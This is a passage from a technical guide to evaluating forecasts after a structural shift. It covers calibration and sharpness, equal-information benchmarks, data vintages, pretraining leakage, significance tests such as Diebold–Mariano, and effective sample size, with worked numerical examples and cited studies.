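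To set a reserve, the finance office needs to know the spread of the annual total, which none of the monthly measures assess. That spread depends on how the monthly errors are related. Suppose the office's forecaster issues Adjusted but wide. If the monthly errors are independent, the annual total has a standard deviation of 52. If most of the spread comes from uncertainty about the size of the fall, which affects every month equally, the standard deviation is about 171. The monthly forecasts are identical in both cases, so no score that treats each month separately can show which reserve is right. The finance office should ask for a forecast distribution of the annual total and score that.

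Evaluators also need to write down the decision and its costs in advance. Otherwise, someone who prefers one forecast can pick a decision that favours it as easily as they can pick a measure that does.

### Sharpness subject to calibration

The evaluator can also maximise sharpness subject to calibration, which means setting aside the miscalibrated forecasts and picking the sharpest of the rest. This works well with plenty of data. Ehm and colleagues compared two methods of forecasting the 90% quantile of wind speed over 5,136 hours. Outcomes stayed below the forecasts 89.7% of the time for one method and 90.9% for the other, so both were close to the target. The first method's forecasts averaged 9.2 metres per second and the second's averaged 9.7. Because wind speed cannot be negative, a lower quantile means a narrower range, so the first method was sharper. The Murphy diagram confirmed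 that it was better.

After a shift, there may be no calibrated forecast to choose. If the evaluator checks only 80% coverage and Ideal is not available, Unchanged but wide is the only one of the four remaining forecasts that qualifies. A stricter check would reject all four and leave them unranked. *A Practical Guide on Graphical Model Validation* (2026), written for insurance pricing, gives an extreme example of the problem with requiring calibration. Almost anyone would prefer a forecast that always equals the outcome plus a small constant to one that always equals the overall mean, but only the second is calibrated.

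A short window also makes the principle favour overconfidence. Suppose a forecaster has the right centre but uses a standard deviation of 4 instead of 5. The 80% intervals then cover only 69% of outcomes, but they would still contain at least 8 of 12 in about 71% of years. An evaluator who treated 8 hits as adequate would usually accept this forecast and then prefer it to Ideal because it is narrower. The forecast is only slightly worse than Ideal, with an expected CRPS of 2.85 against 2.82, but the rule still rewards the error. Proper scores assess calibration and sharpness together, as Lerch and colleagues note, so with only a year of data it is safer to rank forecasts by the primary score and use the calibration checks to diagnose errors.

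## Fair comparison: strong benchmarks and equal information

A comparison can be unfair even when the primary score is well chosen. One forecaster may have had later data than the others or known more about the intervention, and a new method may look good only because its competitors were weak. Unequal data matters especially after a shift, when one more month of data can improve a forecast more than a better method would. In the running example, the rolling naive forecast's expected MAE falls from 20.0 in the first month after the shift to 5.6 in the second.

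### The same origins, horizons and target dates

If forecasts differ in their origins, horizons or target dates, an evaluator may mistake more recent information for skill. Suppose two forecasters both repeat the last observed value, one forecasting one month ahead and the other three months ahead. Their expected MAEs over the first post-shift year are 6.8 and 9.2.

This error can also occur in training, where it is harder to notice. Suppose a model learns to forecast twelve months ahead by pairing each month's data with the value a year later. In *4Cast Lab*, a paper on an open-source forecasting application, Gogas (2026) points out that the last eleven pairs in the training period contain values from after the first scored forecast's origin. If the series shifts during those months, the model's training data already include the shift. Gogas removes these pairs before comparing methods.

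### The same data vintage

Statistical agencies revise their figures, so a series downloaded today may differ from the one a forecaster had at the time. A data vintage is the set of figures available on a given date. *Time-Series Foundation Models That Understand Data Revisions* (Ahmed, 2026) gives the example of an employment estimate for January, which may have one value in February, another in March and a very different one after an annual revision.

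Using the latest vintage makes forecasts look better than they could have been. Suppose the first estimates after the shift in the running example are 4 points too high on average, and the agency corrects them a year later. A forecaster who averaged many first estimates would forecast about 84, with an expected MAE of 5.20 against the corrected outcomes. An evaluator who reran the method on corrected data would get a forecast of about 80 and an MAE of 3.99.

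The outcomes need a fixed vintage too. Ahmed proposes scoring forecasts separately against the first published value and the value in force 180 days later, because these values serve different users and may favour different methods. The proposal has no results on real data yet, but its rule for equal information is good. Methods may summarise the available records differently, but none may use a record that the others could not have had on the forecast date.

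### The same knowledge of the intervention

If only one method is given the date of the intervention, an evaluator cannot tell how much of the difference in scores comes from the date and how much from the method. Where possible, the evaluator can run each method with and without the date. A method that cannot use the date has a real limitation, but the report should identify that limitation as the reason for its poor score.

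Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar compared several strategies on the Australian arrivals and Melbourne pedestrian data described earlier. Besides the adaptive models and the intervention model, they tried treating the disrupted months as missing, replacing them with estimates of what might have happened without the pandemic, and averaging the forecasts from different strategies. They also discussed giving the disrupted period less weight, but did not test this because no suitable software was available.

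For arrivals, treating March 2020 to October 2022 as missing produced forecasts that ignored the pandemic until the end of 2022. The forecasts for 2023 used only two recent observations and were much better, but their intervals were too narrow. Replacing the missing months with averages from earlier years gave similar forecasts and even narrower intervals, because the model treated these averages as real observations. The average of all the strategies was particularly poor for 2021 and 2022 because it combined forecasts of the actual series with forecasts of what would have happened without the pandemic.

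The intervention model did relatively well for 2021, but it included a level shift lasting until October 2022, apparently set with hindsight. Nobody in December 2020 could have known that arrivals would stay low throughout the following year. The pedestrian comparison has a similar problem. The intervention model did slightly better than ARIMA except around the first lockdown, but it used the lockdown dates, and a forecaster working the week before a lockdown may not have known that one was coming. Hyndman and Rostami-Tabar also moved the start of the first lockdown from 31 March to 23 March 2020 because people had already begun staying at home.

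They compared the strategies with plots instead of an accuracy table, arguing that some strategies do not try to forecast the disruption. That is a good reason not to score those strategies during the disruption, but they all try to forecast the period afterwards, so an evaluator could score that period. Hewamalage and colleagues criticise papers that offer plots of a few series as proof that a method works.

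### Refitting and tuning

All methods also need to be refitted on the same schedule. If one model is refitted each month while another keeps its pre-shift coefficients, the second may lose only because it is out of date. If users would refit one method monthly and another yearly, an evaluator may reproduce those schedules, but the result then applies to the schedules as well as the methods.

Tuning must end before the scored period begins, or the method that scores best may have suited those outcomes by chance. Gogas simulated 200 random walks, for which no method is truly better than the naive forecast. When an evaluator tried ten models and kept the one that did best in the test period, the chosen model beat the naive forecast in 32% of the series. Choosing the model on training data reduced this to between 21% and 25%, and also requiring a statistically significant lead reduced it to 1%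 or less.

Gogas's example of US unemployment shows that a model chosen on old data can do worse than a naive forecast when it meets a large shift. The models were trained on monthly data from 1948 to early 2010 and then forecast through 2025. The unemployment rate rose from 4.4% in March 2020 to 14.8% in April. Cross-validation, which tests models on held-out parts of the training data, selected linear models at all four forecast horizons. Their root mean squared errors were 9% to 35% higher than those of the naive forecast.

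| Months ahead | Naive forecast | Selected model | Difference |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.824 | 0.901 | +9% |
| 3 | 1.375 | 1.654 | +20% |
| 6 | 1.711 | 2.312 | +35% |
| 12 | 2.000 | 2.323 | +16% |

A few months dominate these results. The naive one-month-ahead forecast missed April 2020 by 10.4 points, which accounts for about 86% of its total squared error. The selected models probably did worse because they projected part of the jump into the following months. Gogas also fitted each model only once, so the results describe models with up-to-date inputs but coefficients that stayed fixed for 15 years.

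Gradient boosting, a method based on decision trees, had a 19% lower error than the naive forecast at twelve months. The selection procedure had not picked gradient boosting, so Gogas treats this advantage as a hypothesis to test on new data. Someone who chose among the models after seeing the results would probably have reported it as a success.

### Distributions against distributions

When a score evaluates forecast distributions, the benchmark should be a distribution too. Otherwise a method can win merely by including some spread. In the settled months of the running example, a naive forecast given as a single number has an expected CRPS of 5.64. If the forecast is a normal distribution centred on the last value, with a standard deviation of 7.07 to match past monthly changes, its expected CRPS falls to 3.99. A method with a CRPS of 4.5 would score 20% better than the first version but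 13% worse than the second.

Hewamalage and colleagues describe papers that score every method's point forecasts by MAE but train only the proposed method to minimise absolute error. The other methods are trained on squared error, so they estimate the mean, which puts them at a disadvantage.

### A ladder of benchmarks

A new method should be compared with several benchmarks, from the naive forecast to methods that use everything known about the intervention. The table gives expected MAEs for one-month-ahead forecasts in the running example, with 60 months of pre-shift data. The exponential smoothing forecast moves 30% of the way towards each new value.

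| Benchmark | Information about the shift | Month 1 | Months 2–12 | Whole year |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Naive | None | 20.0 | 5.6 | 6.8 |
| Seasonal naive | None | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| Exponential smoothing | None | 20.0 | 6.3 | 7.4 |
| Average of all data | None | 20.0 | 18.2 | 18.4 |
| Average of post-shift data | Date | 20.0 | 4.5 | 5.8 |
| Average effect of earlier shocks | Date and earlier effects | 4.3 | 4.3 | 4.3 |

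The naive forecast is a strong benchmark after a level shift because it adapts within one month. The seasonal naive forecast misses the shift for a full year, so beating it during that year is easy. It is still a useful benchmark for strongly seasonal data if the plain naive forecast is also included.

Automatic exponential smoothing estimates how much weight to give recent data. Automatic ARIMA selects how many past values to use and whether to model changes instead of levels. In the running example, both methods' forecasts would start close to the average of all data, because the noise is independent and recent months are no more informative than older ones. The methods can adapt faster only once the training data include the shift, so evaluators should repeat the selection and estimation at each forecast origin.

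Evaluators can also add an intervention term to these models, such as a variable that is 0 before the known date and 1 afterwards. In the running example, this gives the same forecasts as averaging the post-shift data. It does not help in the first month, when there are no data yet to estimate the effect.

An intercept correction that offsets only the latest error turns Unchanged into 100 + (yₜ − 100) = yₜ, which is the naive forecast. The correction removes the bias but doubles the error variance, from 25 to 50. *Forecasting after the start of a break in trend*, by Castle and colleagues, uses such corrections temporarily to offset the first few errors after a trend changes, then replaces the corrections with an explicit new trend. In the paper's simulations, the replacement was feasible after only two or three periods.

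Forecasting changes instead of levels also helps a model adjust after the level of a series shifts. Gogas tested this on 59 monthly series from the M4 competition. Twelve months ahead, the models selected by cross-validation had an average MASE of 2.21 when they forecast levels and 1.31 when they forecast changes, compared with 1.37 for the naive forecast. Tree-based models did especially badly on levels because they cannot predict values outside the range of their training data. A machine-learning method can therefore lose to ARIMA just because it was trained on levels instead of changes.

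### Borrowing from earlier shocks

Before any post-shift data exist, the best evidence about an intervention may come from similar ones elsewhere. Wang and Eck (2026), in *postshock*, present an R package for this purpose. It estimates the effect αⱼ of each earlier shock *j*, gives it a weight wⱼ, and adds the weighted total to a baseline forecast:

adjusted forecast = baseline forecast + Σ wⱼαⱼ.

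The package chooses the weights so that the earlier cases together resemble the new one on features the analyst selects. By default, the weights are non-negative and add up to one.

In the table, three other regions are assumed to have introduced the same policy and seen falls of 12, 18 and 24 points. Their average gives a forecast of 82, which has an expected MAE of 4.3 from the first month. The forecast's standard deviation is about 8.5, which combines the monthly noise, the variation between regions and the uncertainty in their average. Its expected CRPS is 3.24, better than the 3.70 for Partly adjusted, so a forecaster who could have used such evidence should have to beat this benchmark.

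The adjusted forecast can depend heavily on the weights. In Wang and Eck's example of the oil company ConocoPhillips, the baseline forecast is 39.11. Weighting five earlier episodes equally raises it by 5.62, but the matched weights use only two of them and raise it by 0.64. Analysts should therefore choose the episodes and features before the outcome is known. Wang and Eck also warn that their package does not check whether those features were available at the forecast origin. The theory showing that such adjustments can reduce forecast risk covers a narrower set of models than the package does.

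### When it is better to ignore a shift

Post-shift data are more relevant than older data, but there are fewer of them. Boot and Pick (2019), in *Does modeling a structural break improve forecast accuracy?*, work out when this trade-off favours ignoring the shift. For a simple level shift of size δ, with T₁ observations before it, T₂ after it and noise with standard deviation σ, the two averages have these expected squared errors:

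- Post-shift data: σ² + σ²/T₂
- All data: σ² + σ²/(T₁ + T₂) + [δT₁/(T₁ + T₂)]²

The last term is the squared bias from including the old regime. The two errors are equal when

|δ| = σ√(1/T₁ + 1/T₂).

The right-hand side is the standard error of the estimated shift. So if the date is known, it is better to ignore a shift smaller than one standard error, even if the shift is real.

In the running example, with 60 months before the shift and three after it, the break-even size is about 3 points. For a 2-point shift, the expected squared error is 29.0 using all the data and 33.3 using only post-shift data. Even with a single post-shift month, the break-even size is 5 points, so a 20-point shift is well above it.

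The break-even size is larger if the forecaster has to estimate the date of the shift. With 80 months of data, Boot and Pick's results imply that it rises from 1.6 to about 1.8 points if only the last 12 months come after the shift, and to about 4.7 points if only the first 12 come before it. An error in the date of an early shift tends to discard useful post-shift data, while an error in the date of a late one often adds some old data, which can reduce the variance.

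Boot and Pick applied a test based on this reasoning to a large set of US economic series and found a third to a half as many breaks worth modelling as a standard test indicated. Modelling only those breaks also gave more accurate forecasts on average.

A forecaster can also combine the two averages. The best weight on the full-sample forecast is 1/(1 + ζ), where ζ is the squared ratio of the shift to its standard error. For the 2-point shift this weight is 0.69, and the expected squared error falls to 27.9. For the 20-point shift the weight is only 0.02. But the forecaster has to estimate ζ, and Boot and Pick found the combination less accurate than using all the data when shifts are small and their dates uncertain.

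*Robust forecast methods and monitoring during structural change* (Eklund, Kapetanios and Price, 2013) compares ways to forecast without knowing the date of a break. One method tests for a break every period and, after detecting one, gradually moves weight from the full-sample forecast to the post-break forecast. The alternatives are rolling windows, weights that decline with the age of the data, and averages of forecasts from windows of many lengths. No method was best everywhere. Monitoring for breaks brought only small gains, while averaging over windows was sometimes the best option and lost little accuracy when there was no break. An average over windows is therefore a sensible benchmark when the break date is uncertain.

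### WhatIf-Bench: forecasts that know about the intervention

*WHATIF-BENCH* (Ashok, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark for forecasting the effects of interventions. Its 37,665 tasks use series from simulators of data centres, power grids, road traffic and water networks. The benchmark adds events that temporarily change one to five input variables and have known effects on the target series. Each model is given a history containing earlier events, along with the input values for another event, and forecasts the target during that event. In "Replay" tasks the event repeats input values from the history, while in "Novel" tasks the values go beyond the historical range.

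Skill here is the relative reduction in error compared with a naive forecast that repeats the last value, averaged geometrically over tasks. The table compares two language models, one time-series foundation model (TS-ICL) and two regression methods. The first two columns give skill over all tasks, and the last three use quantile loss.

| Model | Absolute error | Quantile loss | Against linear regression | Replay | Novel |
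|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 72.5% | 72.5% | 63.1% | 84.8% | 50.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 70.0% | 70.0% | 59.6% | 84.3% | 42.6% |
| TS-ICL | 55.3% | 61.3% | 45.3% | 80.4% | 23.6% |
| XGBoost (decision trees) | 42.9% | 42.9% | 21.9% | 65.0% | 6.7% |
| Linear regression | 26.2% | 26.2% | 0% | 49.0% | −6.7% |

Every model did much worse on Novel events. Both language models had a skill of 75% on Novel events with one changed input, but when five inputs changed together, Claude's skill fell to 19% and Gemini's to 15%, below the 27% of the foundation model t0-gamma. With more past events, Claude's skill on Novel events rose from 24% to 58%.

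The naive reference has less information than the models because it does not use the inputs. The history always ends with a quiet stretch, so the naive forecast repeats a normal value and misses the event's effect, much as Unchanged does in the running example. Part of each skill score therefore comes from having information about the event. Ashok and colleagues chose this reference because its forecast is the same for the Replay and Novel versions of a task. They also report skill against linear regression, which does use the inputs. The other models score lower overall against linear regression than against the naive forecast, but their order stays the same. On Novel events alone they score slightly higher, because linear regression does worse there than the naive forecast.

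The regression benchmarks were also fairly weak. They predicted each value from the inputs at that moment and ignored recent values of the target. Adding past values of the target and a few other features raised XGBoost's overall skill from 42.9% to 51.6%, slightly above three of the seven foundation models. Ashok and colleagues chose this version using the test data, which inflates its score, but it still scored below every foundation model on Novel events.

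The published scores also imply that the naive reference has no spread. The average quantile loss used here is half the absolute error for a single-value forecast. The language models and regression methods produce only single values, and each has the same skill on both measures. This is possible only if the naive forecast's quantile loss is also half its absolute error, as it would be if evaluators scored only its median or used the same value for every quantile.

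The foundation models output nine quantiles, and their skill is 6 to 10 points higher on quantile loss than on absolute error. Some of that difference comes from comparing a distribution with a single number. In the running example, the nine deciles of Ideal have a 23% lower quantile loss than a point forecast with the same centre. A naive forecast with quantiles taken from its past errors would be a fairer reference.

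Ashok and colleagues scored the language models on the median alone because asking for many quantiles led to formatting failures. This puts the language models at a disadvantage on quantile loss. Claude's skill is 8 points higher than t0-gamma's on quantile loss and 14 points higher on absolute error. On a second measure, the average share of tasks on which a model beats each competitor, t0-gamma leads Claude by 66% to 63% using quantile loss, but Claude leads by 69% to 61% using absolute error. Absolute error is the fairer basis for comparing the two types of model, although it cannot show whether the language models could produce good intervals.

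WhatIf-Bench is therefore good evidence of how well models use known inputs, but weaker evidence of how well they forecast after a regime shift. The effects of its events follow fixed formulas, and the series return to normal afterwards.

### Shifts in the pretraining data

As Ahmed notes, a pretrained model's weights may already contain information from after a shift. Limiting the model's input to earlier data therefore does not ensure a fair test. For example, a time-series foundation model trained in 2025 may have been trained on data that include the 2020 collapse in Australian arrivals. If it predicted that collapse from data up to 2019, the result would not show that it can forecast a shift absent from its training data.

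Removing the test series from the training data may not be enough, because one event can affect many series. A model trained on airline traffic or hotel bookings from 2020 could learn when the pandemic disrupted travel without being trained on the arrivals data. A language model's training text may also describe the event. WhatIf-Bench replaces the names of its variables with neutral labels, which prevents models from using prior knowledge of those variables.

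The safest test uses a fixed version of the model and only outcomes from after its release. This takes time, and the test period may not contain a shift. Simulated series, as in *Foundation or Formula?*, avoid memorised outcomes but may resemble other simulated series in the training data. A third option is to compare two versions of the same pretrained model, as Ahmed proposes for testing whether information about revisions helps. They share the same pretraining, so any leaked knowledge should largely cancel out when their scores are compared, although it could still make both look more accurate than they are.

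### Forecasters who skip dates

Average scores are not comparable if some forecasters skip difficult dates. Suppose one forecaster in the running example uses the naive forecast all year, while another uses the three-month average but starts only in the fourth month. Their average MAEs are 6.8 and 4.6, so the second appears 33% better. Over the full year, the two methods would have had practically equal average MAEs.

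When forecasters cover different dates, some may face easier months than others, so evaluators often compare them in pairs. For each pair, the evaluator divides one forecaster's average score by the other's, using only the dates on which both made forecasts. A forecaster's relative score is the geometric mean of these ratios over all competitors, usually divided by the benchmark's own relative score.

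However, a comparison on shared dates cannot show how a forecaster would have done on the dates it skipped. In the example, the naive forecast has an MAE of 5.6 in the shared months, so the three-month average still appears 18% better. The comparison leaves out the three-month average's worst months, when it was still catching up with the shift.

The evaluator could instead fill each gap with the benchmark's forecast. Ashok and colleagues do this when a language model returns no valid forecast, which happened in at most 16 tasks per model. In the example, filling the gaps this way would give the three-month average an MAE of 6.1, an apparent advantage of 11%. This approach suits users who need a forecast every month, since they would need a substitute whenever a forecaster gave none. With either approach, evaluators should report how many dates each forecaster skipped and whether those dates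 fell in the transition.

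## How much a single shift can show

Even in a fair comparison, one forecast may score better by chance. Evaluators usually check for this with a significance test, but a shift can make the test invalid. A valid result would still describe only the shift that happened, and most people choosing a method want to know how it will perform after the next one.

### The Diebold–Mariano test

For forecasts A and B, the Diebold–Mariano (DM) test described earlier uses the loss differential on each date:

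dₜ = loss of Aₜ − loss of Bₜ.

The loss can be the absolute error, the squared error or a score such as the CRPS. A negative average favours A. The test statistic divides the average differential d̄ by its estimated standard error:

DM = d̄ / √{[γ₀ + 2(γ₁ + … + γₕ₋₁)] / n},

where n is the number of dates, h is the horizon, γ₀ is the variance of the differential and γₖ is its covariance with its own value k dates earlier.

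The covariances are there because forecasts more than one step ahead overlap. If a series is a random walk, the errors of three-month-ahead forecasts issued in June and July both include the changes in August and September. They share two of their three monthly changes, so their correlation is 2/3. Treating the errors as independent would usually understate the standard error.

In small samples the test rejects too often. *Forecasting and Explaining the Phillips Curve* (2026) uses the standard correction by Harvey, Leybourne and Newbold, which multiplies the statistic by

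√{[n + 1 − 2h + h(h − 1)/n] / n}

and compares the result with Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) applies the same correction to samples of 204 to 208 observations, which it calls modest. With only 12 monthly forecasts, the factor is 0.96 one month ahead, 0.79 three months ahead and 0.54 six months ahead. Twelve months ahead it is exactly zero, so the corrected test can never find a difference.

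Even at a one-month horizon, one year of post-shift data is usually too little to detect the 1.2-point gap in MAE between Partly adjusted and Ideal. The test statistic would typically be about 1.2, below the 5% critical value of 2.2. An evaluator would need about five years of post-shift data for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

If an outcome is inside both forecasters' intervals, their interval scores differ only by the difference in width, which is known beforehand. Coelho (2026), in *Comparing tail forecasts*, shows that the effective sample size is therefore the number of misses. Suppose two forecasters issue monthly 95% intervals of constant width, one calibrated and the other too narrow, covering only 90% of outcomes. In 28% of years, all twelve outcomes are inside both forecasters' intervals. The score differential is then the same every month, so its standard error is zero and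 the Diebold-Mariano statistic is infinite in favour of the narrower intervals, even though they are the worse forecast.

Coelho found that the usual small-sample corrections do not solve this, but a bootstrap version of the test largely does. The problem also appeared in real data, when Coelho compared risk forecasts at the 97.5% level for seven stock indices in 250-day windows. Of the significant results that favoured the less cautious model, 18.4% contradicted the ranking on the remaining days, compared with 6.9% of those that favoured the more cautious one.

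### When one date dominates

A very large shock can also hide a real difference between two forecasts. Iacone, Rossini and Viselli (2024), in *Comparing predictive ability in presence of instability over a very short time*, prove that if nearly all of the difference comes from one date, the Diebold-Mariano (DM) statistic tends to 1 in absolute value, however large the shock.

The simplest case takes only a few lines. Suppose two forecasts have equal losses on every date except one, when they differ by D. Over T dates:

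- The average differential is D/T.
- The sample variance is (D² − D²/T)/(T − 1) = D²/T.
- The standard error is the square root of (D²/T)/T, which is D/T.

The ratio of the average to its standard error is therefore exactly 1 if D is positive and −1 if it is negative. The size of D doesn't affect the ratio, because doubling D doubles both the average and its standard error. Since the critical value is about 2, the test never finds a significant difference.

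The shock can also hide an advantage that exists on all the other dates. Suppose A's small, steady lead over 100 dates gives a DM statistic of 4 in absolute value. On one further date, A's lead is 50 times the standard deviation of the usual noise. A's average lead more than doubles, but the statistic falls to about 1.8. In the theorem by Iacone and colleagues, the effect on the test depends on the shock's size relative to the square root of the number of dates. A shock that grows more slowly than that square root does no harm in large samples, while one that grows faster leaves the test unable to detect any difference between the forecasts.

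Casini and Perron describe a similar failure in tests for structural breaks. In simulations with autocorrelated errors, one common test became less likely to detect a change in the mean as the change grew, and its power could fall to zero.

Iacone and colleagues illustrate the problem with estimates of current-quarter growth in US nominal GDP, called nowcasts. They compare the median response in the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a benchmark that always predicts zero growth. The benchmark ignores inflation and normal economic growth, so the survey should be much more accurate.

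| | 2000 to 2019 | With the first three quarters of 2020 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Average squared error, survey | 0.37 | 0.59 |
| Average squared error, benchmark | 1.66 | 3.77 |
| Survey's error as a share of the benchmark's | 22% | 16% |
| DM statistic | −7.27 | −1.92 |

The survey tracked the 2020 collapse and rebound well, so its relative lead grew. But the absolute value of the Diebold-Mariano statistic fell below the critical value of 2.03, so the lead was no longer significant. The paper labels these averages root mean squared errors, but its other statistics are consistent only with mean squared errors. If they are mean squared errors, three of the 83 quarters account for about 61% of the total difference.

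### Leaving the shock out or scoring it separately

Iacone and colleagues recommend leaving such brief periods out of the pooled test. With 2020 left out, the test shows whether the survey is more accurate in ordinary quarters. A post-shift evaluation scores exactly the dates the test omits, to show which forecast was more accurate during the pandemic. Someone whose losses come mainly from crises needs the 2020 scores, even though they rest on one event and no test can generalise from it.

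An evaluator can therefore report a significance test on the ordinary dates and give the scores for the excluded dates without claiming significance. The excluded dates should come from a timetable or another source fixed in advance, because dropping the dates with the largest loss differentials would be another form of selection by outcome.

If the shift lasts, only the transition is brief, so an evaluator testing which method is better in the new regime can reasonably leave out the first few months. Leaving out the whole post-shift period would discard the evidence the evaluator wants.

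### The fluctuation test and the S test

The DM test checks for a constant difference over the whole period, so it can miss one that changes sign, such as the difference between the naive forecast and the three-month average over the first post-shift year.

Giacomini and Rossi's fluctuation test is designed for such cases. It calculates a statistic like the DM statistic over a moving window of k dates,

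Fₛ = (sum of dₜ over the window) / (σ̂√k),

and takes its largest absolute value. Here σ̂ is the square root of the differential's long-run variance, estimated from all dates. Because the test picks the most extreme of many windows, the critical value is higher than for the DM test, at 3.01 if each window covers 30% of the dates.

The test assumes the window is a substantial share of a long sample and contains many dates. In a twelve-month evaluation, a 30% window would contain fewer than four dates. Very short windows also produce too many false positives. A single extreme date also inflates σ̂, so the test can fail in the same way as the DM test. In the GDP example, adding the 2020 quarters lowered its statistic from 5.83 to 2.49.

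The S test, which Iacone and colleagues adapt from a test by Andrews, checks whether the loss differential was unusual on the known date of a brief disturbance. The evaluator squares that differential's deviation from the average and compares it with the squared deviations on the other dates. If it exceeds 95% of them, the deviation is significant at the 5% level. The differentials need not be normally distributed, but the test assumes that those on the other dates all have the same distribution, so their variance cannot change over time. It also needs at least about 20 stable dates to estimate the 95% threshold.

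Iacone and colleagues compared the tests in simulations with 80 dates. Two forecasters observed the same predictor with measurement error, and on certain dates the variance of one forecaster's measurement error was four times as large. The table shows how often each test found a difference at the 5% level.

| Dates with the larger measurement error | DM test | Fluctuation test | S test |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
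| All 80 | 100% | 99% | 5% |
| The last 20 | 55% | 88% | 15% |
| The last one | 5% | 3% | 43% |

Each test is best at detecting the kind of difference it was designed for. The S test cannot detect a constant advantage, because then no date is unusual.

If the disturbance lasts several dates, the S test also needs an estimate of how the differentials on neighbouring dates are related. Iacone and colleagues advise estimating this from the stable dates alone. With that estimate, the statistic for the three 2020 quarters in the GDP example was 3,060, above its critical value of 3.6. When the estimate included 2020, the statistic was 0.21, below a critical value of 1.92.

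The S test is less suitable for a full post-shift year because sixty months of earlier data contain only five separate twelve-month periods for comparison. Even a significant result shows only that the forecasts' relative accuracy changed at that time, not which method will do better after another shift.

Forecast-breakdown tests check whether one forecast's accuracy has changed, which does not show whether another method would have done better. In *Testing for a Forecast Accuracy Breakdown under Long Memory*, Kreye and Sibbertsen (2024) test for a break in a forecast's average squared error at an unknown date. They found that the energy crisis that began in 2021 caused such a break in forecasts of European electricity prices, but their results for the United States were mixed.

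### Many series and one shock

Evaluators often try to compensate for a short period by using many series. This helps less than it seems to, because a common shock affects the series together. If n loss differentials have the same variance and each pair has correlation ρ, their average is as precise as the average of

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

independent ones. This is the effective sample size. For 300 series with a correlation of 0.3, it is 300/90.7, or about 3.3. Adding more series hardly helps, since the effective number can never exceed 1/ρ, which is also about 3.3.

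The relevant correlation is between the loss differentials, not between the series themselves. Two hospitals can have similar admissions but independent differentials if method A beats method B at one and loses at the other for unrelated reasons. After a shift, though, one method often adapts faster everywhere, which makes the differentials correlated.

An evaluator cannot detect this problem from the spread across series. Suppose A's lead averages 2 points across 300 series, with a standard deviation of 10. The usual formula gives a standard error of 10/√300, or 0.58, so the lead appears to be about 3.5 standard errors. With a correlation of 0.3 between series, the correct standard error is about 6.6, and the lead is 0.3 standard errors. The part of the differential that all series share moves every lead by the same amount, so it does not change the spread. An evaluator cannot estimate that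 part from one date or one shock.

The smaller standard error is appropriate when the question is only which method did better across all hospitals affected by one pandemic wave. If the 300 hospitals are a random sample of that group, they can show this quite precisely, but they provide much less evidence about the next wave.

### Resampling whole dates

Block resampling by date keeps this dependence in the calculation. The evaluator draws dates at random with replacement and includes every series on each chosen date. If neighbouring dates are also related, the evaluator draws blocks of consecutive dates instead. The evaluator repeats this many times and recalculates the average differential each time to get a range for that average.

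A simpler option is to average the differentials across series on each date and test the resulting single series. *Electricity Market Predictability* (2025) similarly averages the daily differentials within each month before applying the DM test, so that the values tested have little autocorrelation.

In *Severe but Harmless*, Bishi, Okonkwo and Okunoye (2026) show how much the choice of resampling unit can affect an interval's width. They ranked six traffic forecasting methods by MAE on weekdays and again at weekends, using 716 sensors from the LargeST-SD dataset. Kendall's τ between the two rankings, which equals 1 when they are identical, was 0.33. The rankings never changed when they resampled sensors, so the 95% interval for τ ran from 0.33 to 0.33. Resampling days instead gave an interval from 0.20 to 0.47. All the sensors recorded the same weekends, so resampling them could not show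 how much the result depended on which weekends were in the data.

After one policy change, every post-shift date belongs to the same event, so resampling those dates shows only how the score might vary with different ordinary noise in the same new regime. It does not show how the score might vary with a larger shift or one in the opposite direction. Short samples also limit resampling, since twelve months contain only four non-overlapping three-month blocks, which give at most 35 different resamples.

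Evaluators need more than one shift to learn which method generally forecasts better after a shift. If two methods are equally good, the chance that the same one wins after all five of five independent shifts is 1 in 16. For six shifts it is 1 in 32, so even a perfect record is not significant at the 5% level until the sixth shift. Real shifts are rare, and related ones are not independent. Melbourne's six lockdowns, for example, affected the same city during the same pandemic. Simulation is one way to get more cases.

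### The same series with and without a shift

In *SynForecast*, Sprangers, Challu and colleagues (2026) present a library that can generate the same artificial series with and without a shift. They created sets of 300 monthly series with 144 observations each, then added one level shift of three times the series' median standard deviation, leaving everything before it unchanged. They used three methods to forecast the last 18 months of both versions and repeated the experiment five times with new series.

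The methods were the seasonal naive forecast, automatic exponential smoothing and NHITS, a neural network that used only the last 18 observations. The table combines the errors without a shift and the average changes the shift caused. MASE uses the scale of the unshifted series throughout.

| Position of the shift | Seasonal naive | Exponential smoothing | NHITS |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No shift | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.72 |
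| 36 months before the forecast origin | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.73 |
| 6 months before | 2.15 | 0.96 | 2.11 |
| 1 month before | 2.63 | 2.25 | 2.62 |
| 6 months after | 2.15 | 2.09 | 2.05 |

NHITS is the most accurate of the three methods when there has been no shift or the shift was long ago. Six months after a shift, exponential smoothing has less than half the error of the other two. One month after a shift, all three do badly. The best method therefore depends on how long ago the shift happened, which an evaluation from a single origin cannot show.

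The paired design isolates the effect of the shift, because each series serves as its own control. With real data, nobody can observe what would have happened without the shift. However, the design is less realistic, because all the shifts are sudden, permanent and of the same relative size, and the forecasters get no notice of them. The results follow from how each method uses past data, so the general pattern probably carries over to other series, but the exact numbers may not.

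### Whether larger shifts do more damage

Bishi and colleagues tested whether the size of a shift predicts the loss of accuracy, using two time-series foundation models, Chronos-2 and TimesFM, on three traffic datasets. For each dataset, they compared weekdays with weekends, peak hours with off-peak hours, and one group of sensors with another. They measured each difference mainly by the Wasserstein-1 distance, which is the average distance between matching quantiles of two distributions.

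Larger differences did not lead to larger errors. Over the nine comparisons, the rank correlation between the size of the difference and the change in MAE was −0.47 (p = 0.20). The largest increase in MAE was 29%, for Chronos-2 on LargeST-SD weekends, where TimesFM's MAE rose by 8%. Yet the weekend difference was the smallest of the three in that dataset. The largest was between peak and off-peak hours, where both models' errors fell by about a third.

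Part of the explanation is that some periods are easier to forecast. When Bishi and colleagues measured accuracy relative to a historical average, the correlation was only 0.02. Another part is that these models subtract the mean of the recent observations and divide by their standard deviation before forecasting, then reverse both steps afterwards. If the recent observations and the outcomes both rise by 1,000, the forecasts also rise by 1,000 and the errors stay the same, although the Wasserstein distance is 1,000.

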